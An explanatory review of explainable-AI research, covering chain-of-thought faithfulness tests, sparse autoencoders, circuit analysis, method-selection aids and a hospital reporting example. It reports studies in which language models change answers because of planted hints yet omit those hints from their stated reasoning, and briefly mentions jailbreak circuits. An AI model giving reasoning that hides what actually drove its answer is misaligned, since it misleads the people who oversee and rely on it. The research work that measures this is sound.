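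Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it meets four conditions. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is questionable because they accept that a model can reason badly, and an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail that condition.

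In the best-known test, a researcher adds a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", keeps the cases where the model switches to C, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then ran two other tests on the failed explanations.

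| Test | What the tester does | The reasoning is faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a hint that changes the answer | The text mentions the hint |
| Filler | Replaces the text with "..." | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of one step | The answer it gives without writing any reasoning changes |

In many settings, more than 20% of the failed explanations passed the filler test, and in one setting 60% did. For the smallest model, at least half of the failed explanations that could be given the unlearning test passed it.

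These tests can give opposite results for the same text. Suppose a loan file contains a note that a manager wants the applicant refused. A language model recommends refusal and cites a delinquency and high credit utilization as its reasons. If the note changed the decision, the text fails the hint test for omitting it. If the model would have recommended approval without writing those reasons, the same text passes the filler test. Both results are correct, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the note. The filler test can also fail an accurate explanation, because a model may describe its reasons correctly even if it could have reached its answer without writing anything.

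Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 explanations per question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and generating more explanations hardly helped when the hint was a mark beside an answer or a piece of metadata. They interpret the increase with more explanations as evidence that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, while someone who read only one would still miss it 87% of the time.

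Even the hint test can give different results depending on how the texts are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of judging the same texts from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open models. A search for set patterns of words found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to catch what the search missed raised this to 82.6%. The figure was 69.7% with a separate language model meant to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

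The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of those texts as faithful, and the stricter judge 53.9%. A text such as "the professor suggests C, but let me check" mentions the hint without stating that it decided the answer. Changing the judge also moved one model from first place to seventh. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by the stricter one. Its earlier score of 39% came from a different prompt and a different version of the model.

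If all these tests measured the same quality, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with three models and two sets of questions. Four of its tests altered the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake or using filler. Training on one of these four improved results on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two-thirds, when chance might produce about half. Training on the unlearning test carried over more often, improving results on the tests of written reasoning in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests therefore overlap but are not interchangeable, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends using them together.

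*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models it had already ranked by how often they acknowledged hints. One measure, of whether the written reasoning was necessary, clearly separated the models but ranked them in the opposite order. This reversal counts against the measure only if the hint test is the right standard.

### Components found by sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the list x as a sum:

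x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a component, a fixed pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and z is its strength for the current token. Researchers usually call the components features, although they are not inputs to the model. There may be 73,728 of them, with only 80 to 320 active at once. Training minimizes

squared error of the sum + λ × number of active components

where λ sets how strongly to favour fewer components. A language model or a person then reads the texts that activate a component most and gives it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

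A label that links a model component to a concept is accurate in a weak sense if the component is active when the concept is present, and in a stronger sense if strengthening the component, which researchers call steering, makes the model write about the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two Gemma models, at two layers each, using 500 concepts per layer.

For detection, each method had to separate texts containing a concept from texts without it, and was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was zero if any rating was zero.

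| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in plain words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of retraining) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, component chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the model's internal numbers over texts with the concept and over texts without it, then takes the difference between the two averages. It beat the autoencoder on both tasks.

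The last row suggests that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose a component for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The comparison also favours the simple methods in one respect, because AxBench doesn't test whether a method can find new concepts. An autoencoder can help researchers find concepts they weren't looking for, while the simple methods need examples of a concept someone has already thought of.

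Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels also improve steering. They matched components to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. For several forums, steering with these components came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. Because they kept only the best matches, the result shows that some components have accurate labels and real effects, but not that a typical component does.

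A stronger claim is that the components are the units the model computes with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 active at a time. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Reproducing the data well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right components.

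The team then built baselines for real language models by keeping parts of the autoencoder random. These baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on how well labels predicted a component's activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They also matched the trained autoencoders on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), a test in which a researcher changes components so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

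The baseline that matched trained autoencoders in causal editing was a mild one, because each component could still learn by turning up to about 37 degrees away from a random starting direction. Completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, clearly below the 0.72 to 0.74 of trained autoencoders, so training does contribute something. But a high score for causal editing doesn't show that the model uses those components as its own units, since components that stay close to random can achieve it.

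### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce one behaviour. In a common test case, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". Researchers look for a set of internal connections that still gives the right answer when they switch off the other connections or replace the signals in them with ones from a different sentence. They may also remove the circuit to see whether the model fails.

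An attribution graph traces the computation for one prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers first replace some of the network's layers with simpler ones made of sparse components. They then fix the remaining non-linear parts at the values they had for that prompt, so that effects simply add up. The effect of component s on component t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

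where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the path between them. If the activity is 2 and the weight 0.5, s contributes 1. After researchers remove the small effects, experts interpret what is left. Like LIME, the graph is a local linear approximation, and it describes a stand-in for the model.

Several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

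They also did the reverse, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. Two different algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. In further experiments, networks with five neurons per layer had a median of 910,000 circuit explanations, compared with 38 for networks with two. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but no network had exactly one.

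Tiny networks may be unusual, but in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After finding one circuit for the task of choosing the right name, they searched for a second, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit chose the right name every time when run alone.

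Removing either circuit reduced the rest of the network to about 46% accuracy, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Each circuit therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, so these tests can't single out either as the model's mechanism. Both might be real, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that a larger model, Llama-2 7B, has parallel pathways that write the same answer at the same time.

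*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components stay similar across examples of a task, but removing them damages other tasks just as much. Circuits made of single neurons affect mainly their own task but vary from one example to the next. Even paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays stable when the examples change. Stability would make circuits easier to reproduce, but a stable circuit could still be one of many for the same task.

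This matters if a company uses a circuit as legal evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asked whether two analysts using the same software would file compatible statements. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 and the name task, then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread.

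About half of the combinations produced a circuit. Among those, two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. When both combinations scored circuits the same way, they still disagreed 59.4% of the time. Even when the circuits were the same size and the statements covered only location, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

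The circuits therefore contain some information. The 73.2% is not the chance that two working analysts would disagree, because analysts tend to use the same few popular settings, and Mahale studied only one task on one old model. A provider could still choose the settings that gave the statement it preferred, as a lender can choose its reference applicant.

### Whether interventions supply the missing ground truth

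Researchers with access to a model's internals can test claims that input-based methods can't. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its explanation described only adding the digits and carrying the one. An attribution graph showed that the model had also used a kind of lookup table for sums like "something near 36 plus something near 60". Comparing inputs and outputs could not have revealed this, because both procedures give 95.

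Some researchers see such work as progress towards testable claims. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a study in which Hanna and Ameisen asked whether language models plan rhymes. They set two conditions that a component could fail to meet: it has to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and causally affect that word.

Researchers are also making it less subjective to interpret graphs. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work relied on people inspecting each component by hand. Their software groups the components, describes each group in words, and scores the descriptions automatically. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), and researchers could use those groups to steer the model.

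Moshkovitz and colleagues see explanation methods continuing to proliferate. Of the papers they surveyed, 31% covered concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% covered mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution. The newer methods therefore make up much of a literature that rarely defines what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct this criticism at methods that promise to help particular users, and exempt research that studies a model's internals mainly to understand how deep learning works.

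Interventions supply a ground truth, but for a narrower claim than most explanations make. If strengthening a component makes a model write about baseball, then the component does have that effect on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm a component's true label. It would confirm what the component can do at that strength, but not that the component is a unit of the model's own computation, because nearly random components passed the causal editing test.

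In the loan example, knowing the effect of every possible change didn't determine how to divide a joint effect. A researcher who intervenes inside a network must likewise choose what to replace a signal with, which signals to change together and which output to measure. Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in their XOR network and still found thousands of explanations that passed. Interventions can rule out false explanations, but researchers need another criterion to choose among those that pass.

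Several surviving explanations may be acceptable for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, and they draw a comparison with physics, where two formulations of mechanics make identical predictions. Contradictory accounts of the same system are a harder problem for a regulator than for an engineer who wants to block a jailbreak and needs only one group of components that works.

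Researchers have also begun to use internal methods to check stated reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a model's written steps with circuits traced for the same text. Because the circuits come from an approximate replacement model, a mismatch could mean that either the written reasoning or the approximation is wrong.

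Some questions about a language model can be answered without examining its internals. The lender can find out whether the manager's note affected the loan recommendation by deleting the note and running the model again, several times if its answers vary.

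## Choosing a method, recording the choice, or using none

An explanation method often enters a project because the software includes it, and people look for a use afterwards. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from the need instead. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need.
2. Turn those needs into a formal problem with stated requirements.
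3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test the method on data for which the correct explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

A hospital or bank rarely designs its own explanation method, but it can follow the same steps and search for an existing method at step 3 instead.

Step 2 may end the search early by showing that no method could answer the question from the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that advice on changing an outcome generally requires complete knowledge of the causes involved, which observational records alone can't supply. A hospital that wants to know which treatment would prevent a patient's decline should check whether its data can answer that question before it compares SHAP with LIME.

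Nobody can prove mathematically that the formal problem matches what the users meant, so Haufe and colleagues want people from different professions to agree on it. They describe their process as preliminary, and their examples illustrate single steps rather than a project that completed all six steps.

### Matching a question to a method

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, give a name to what goes wrong when people skip the early steps. The selection problem occurs when

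ê ∉ E*(ω)

Here ω is the user's situation, which consists of the case, the model's output and what the user doesn't understand about it. E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would resolve the user's uncertainty, and ê is the technique the user or developer picked. For example, a refused applicant who wants to know what to change may get a chart of Shapley values. The software never receives the applicant's question, so it can't detect that the chart doesn't answer it.

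Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to read a plain-language question and pass it to a suitable explanation tool. Their example design uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among four techniques for medical images.

With older aids, people do more of the work of matching methods to needs. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, describe each method on an "ID card" and each user's needs on another card, and an expert compares the two. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, offer a flowchart based on the high-risk areas in the EU's AI Act. It leads to one or more of six desired qualities: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability against expert knowledge, actionability and scalability. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents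 a tool that ranks methods by weighted criteria. The tool applies ten ranking formulas and gives each method points for its place in each ranking.

| Aid | What the user must supply | What makes the match | Testing with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeire and colleagues | Answers to a questionnaire, plus a card for each method | An expert's judgement | Feedback on the questionnaire from real use cases, but no reported test of the choices |
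| Krutský and colleagues | The application, the audience and its purpose | A flowchart, then a comparison of methods | One worked example and no reported user test |
| Weighted ranking | Candidate methods, their scores and usually the weights | Ten formulas | 70 people rated explanations in one example, but no reported test of the tool |
| Vlases and Morrison | A question in plain words | A language model | None; they leave a comparison to future work |

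None of the four papers shows that its aid helps people choose better methods. Each aid also contains value judgements that users could easily miss.

The important judgement in using the flowchart is whose needs to enter, and the chart has no rule for whose should come first. Krutský and colleagues give the example of a system that watches students for cheating during exams. If the explanation is for the school, the chart's recommendations are faithfulness, intuitiveness, robustness and verifiability. If it is for an accused student who wants to change the decision, they would include actionability but not robustness or verifiability.

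The ranking tool shows its weights, but the choice of how to measure each criterion is also a judgement, and it can be harder to see. In one example, a team chooses a method to explain why a model labelled an image as hateful, and LIME ranks first. Trustworthiness gets almost half the total weight (0.476), on the grounds that users must be able to trust that the explanation isn't misleading. But its score came from asking 70 people aged 18 to 22 whether the explanation gave them more confidence in the model's decision. A persuasive but false explanation could score well on this question, and none of the other four criteria measured accuracy either.

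The tool can also calculate the weights automatically, giving more weight to criteria on which the methods' scores differ. In a diabetes example, it gave no weight to how well the methods convey uncertainty, because all three scored the same. This doesn't change the winner, but the ranking can't show a doctor who needs to see the uncertainty whether any of the three conveys it well enough. A ranking has a winner even when none of the methods is good enough, so the hospital should set minimum standards first.

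In a credit example with 23 criteria, SHAP won with the automatic weights. When the tool changed the weights to test how stable this result was, LIME won 81.5% of the 200 runs. The paper concludes that LIME is the more dependable choice. However, each run added the same amount, between −0.4 and 0.4, to every weight and then rescaled them. The original weights averaged about 0.04, so a large addition makes them nearly equal. For example, adding 0.4 turns a weight of 0.10 into 0.049 and a weight of 0.02 into 0.041. The result largely shows that LIME wins when all the criteria count about equally, and weighting them equally is another value judgement.

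Whoever writes the language model's instructions has to judge which technique suits which question. These instructions would have to be very detailed. The question "Which factors mattered most?" clearly calls for feature attribution, but occlusion and Shapley values, both feature attribution methods, give different answers to it in the loan example. The language model also needs to be able to reply that no available technique fits.

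Vermeire and colleagues leave the judgement to the expert but want the expert to document the analysis, including the risks of the chosen method. This is good advice for users of any of the four aids. An aid can produce a shortlist of methods, but the hospital or bank still has to test them.

### What to write down

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution:

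1. The model and the output to explain
2. What counts as a feature
3. The reference
4. The rule for removing or altering features
5. The path or sampling scheme
6. The mathematical properties the method does and doesn't have
7. The approximation error and random settings
8. The result of a sanity check
9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. Known ways the method can fail in this setting

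This reporting format is a proposal, not an agreed standard. The sample report on a credit model fits in one paragraph. It lists 14 features, exact Shapley values and 1,000 reference records, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. It also gives an infidelity of 0.012, but no threshold for deciding whether that is good enough.

The checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues covers the purpose more fully. Its five points are a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the objective, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users in their real setting. Both checklists are for research papers. A hospital also needs to set its pass marks in advance and name the people who may overrule the model.

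Sarpong and Commey also suggest how to investigate a disagreement between two methods. The investigator checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compares their references and removal rules, and then measures the approximation error in each. The disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. In the loan example, occlusion and Shapley values still disagree after every check, so the record also has to include what the explanation means.

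### A hospital's record

In an invented example, a hospital model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and alerts a nurse when the estimate reaches 15%. A developer suggests SHAP because the software includes it, but a clinician first asks the nurses what they would do with an explanation. The nurses want to know what has changed since the patient last seemed safe, so they can repeat doubtful readings and decide what to examine first.

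The team sorts the model's inputs into eight groups, such as breathing and circulation, then replaces one group at a time with the patient's earlier readings. Suppose a patient's estimate has risen from 6% to 24%. With the earlier breathing readings it would be 11%, with the earlier circulation readings 17%, and with the earlier blood tests 22%. The screen lists breathing first because replacing it produces the largest fall. The three falls add up to 22 points, but the estimate rose by only 18, so the screen must not present them as shares of the rise.

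| Entry | What the developer and clinician write |
|---|---|
| Question | Which changes in this patient's readings raised the estimate above the alert level? |
| User and action | A ward nurse, who repeats doubtful readings and decides whether to call a doctor |
| Claim | "With the earlier breathing readings and everything else unchanged, the model's estimate would be 11% instead of 24%." |
| Reference | The patient's latest complete readings from a time when the estimate was below 15%. If there are none, the screen shows no explanation. |
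| Method | Replace each of the eight groups, then each of the 28 pairs. |
| Accuracy tests and pass marks | A second programmer's code must match every number for 500 past alerts to within 0.1 points. At least 95% of the altered records must resemble a real patient's, by a measure the team sets beforehand. In a test model that has learned a planted rule under which either of two groups is enough to raise the risk, the screen must show the pair in at least 90% of cases. |
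| User study and pass marks | Nurses review past cases with the estimate alone or with the explanation added. The explanation must raise the share of correct decisions by at least 5 percentage points. It may raise the share of wrong estimates that nurses follow by at most 5 points. |
| Known failures | Age and long-term illnesses almost never appear as reasons. A faulty earlier reading distorts the comparison. The top group doesn't show which treatment would help. The screen can miss joint effects of three or more groups. |
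| Who may overrule | Any nurse may call a doctor without an alert. Only a senior doctor may dismiss an alert, and must record why. The head of patient safety may switch off the explanations or the model. |
| Changes | The developer and the clinician must both sign any change to the reference or the pass marks. A new version of the model has to pass all the tests again. |

The hospital's claim describes the result of running the model, so the accuracy tests check for programming errors, unrealistic records and missed joint effects. A benchmark that scores attributions on whether they add up to the total would test a different claim.

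This choice of reference helps the nurse but makes the screen less useful to an auditor. A patient's age and long-term illnesses are almost always the same in both sets of readings, so they cancel out. If the model wrongly gave asthmatic patients a low risk, as in the pneumonia project, the screen would never show it. The hospital needs a separate check for such errors.

The user study adapts a design from *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar. Nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free bed in intensive care. They first choose alone, then see a model's ranking and may change their minds. One group sees only the ranking, and two other groups each see a different kind of explanation as well. The model is right in 80% of cases, so the researchers can measure both overreliance (following a wrong recommendation) and underreliance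 (rejecting a right one). The seminar's participants planned this experiment but didn't run it.

The hospital's limit on overreliance is harder to test than its other pass mark. Detecting a 5-point gain in accuracy takes about 900 decisions per group, but only about 180 of those would involve wrong estimates if the model is right 80% of the time. If nurses follow 40% of the wrong estimates, the difference between the two groups' rates has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,700 decisions per group, assuming the decisions are independent. The hospital could include more model errors, but Stumpf and colleagues warn that unrealistically low accuracy could bias participants against the AI.

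If the explanation fails either accuracy or user tests, the record should say so, and the screen should show the estimate alone.

### Models that people can read

The hospital could instead replace the model with one simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation that fully matched the opaque model would make that model unnecessary, and one that doesn't match it is wrong or incomplete somewhere. A readable model avoids this problem because people read the same formula that makes the prediction.

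*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Rudin in which a method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, also prefer readable models where feasible.

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Krutský and colleagues describe this trade-off as an observed fact but cite only one comparative study for it. The studies described earlier give mixed evidence. The readable pneumonia model slightly outperformed a random forest, but linear models were less accurate than neural networks on all three of Schwarzschild and colleagues' datasets. The linear results are weak evidence about readable models in general, since the pneumonia model was readable without being linear.

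A hospital can choose between an opaque model and a readable one by training both and comparing them on new records from its own patients. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate and the nurses can handle 100 alerts. If the opaque model catches 40 of the 50 and the readable one catches 39, the hospital can weigh one more missed patient per 1,000 against the errors that doctors might find by reading the formula. A single accuracy score would make this trade-off harder to see.

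Haufe and colleagues reply that people can misread simple models too, for instance when a suppressor variable has a large weight. They therefore call the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading, though they accept that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Their argument is a good reason not to read medical facts directly from a formula, but it doesn't weaken the claim that a readable formula correctly shows what the model computes.

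Someone who uses a readable model also has to choose which reasons to give. The loan formula is short enough to print on a card, but the lender still has to decide how to treat its joint effect when explaining a decision.

### Validation without explanations

Afroogh and colleagues propose verifying the outputs of opaque models instead of giving users post-hoc explanations of them. They argue that people could rely on an AI system whose outputs qualified experts have tested, just as patients rely on prescriptions without knowing how the drugs work because they trust certified doctors and pharmacists. Their plan has eight parts, including feedback from experts, standard tests for each field, review panels, certification and audits of accuracy in different settings. Developers could still study a model's internals to find faults.

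They also reject expert approval of the explanations as a compromise. If an explanation misdescribes the model, an expert's approval only makes the error more convincing. They cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This fits the fraud-review experiments, which found that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions.

Their logical argument against explanations is weaker. They say a complete explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary, while an incomplete one would need a further explanation, and so on without end. But an incomplete explanation can still make a true, limited claim. The hospital's statement about the breathing readings leaves out most of the model, but anyone with access to the model can check the statement with a single run.

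Validation may be enough for the nurse who receives an alert. If a randomized trial showed that the alerts saved lives, the hospital would have good reason to use them even without explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful if a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

Validation requires known outcomes, however, and decisions can hide those outcomes. Stumpf and colleagues note this problem with refused loan applicants. In a hospital, an alert that saves a patient can look like a false alarm in the records. The hospital can reduce this problem by first running the model without sending alerts, but it will face the same difficulty when monitoring the model after alerts begin.

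Validation also measures how often a model is wrong, but doesn't show whether it is wrong about a particular person. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish the people who use a system from those who only receive its predictions, such as mortgage applicants and hospital patients. They list giving informed consent and contesting a decision among the reasons for wanting an explanation. An applicant who learns only that independent experts have certified the model can't tell that the lender has the wrong figure for their credit utilization, or that paying down their cards would get them the loan. Similarly, a patient refused an intensive care bed can't point out that the model wasn't given a recent test result.

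A false explanation wouldn't help either of them, and some of what they need doesn't require a post-hoc method. The lender or hospital can show the person the data it used, correct any errors and run the model again. It can also provide someone who has the authority to change the decision. An American lender would still have to state its principal reasons, not just provide a certificate of accuracy.

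McDermid and colleagues add that explanation methods describe a model but don't justify its decisions, because the reasons for a feature's weight come from choices people made during development. If a patient's family asks why the cut-off for an alert was 15%, they won't find the reason in a chart of features or a validation report. The people who chose the cut-off have to explain it, so the hospital should add their names and reasons to its record.
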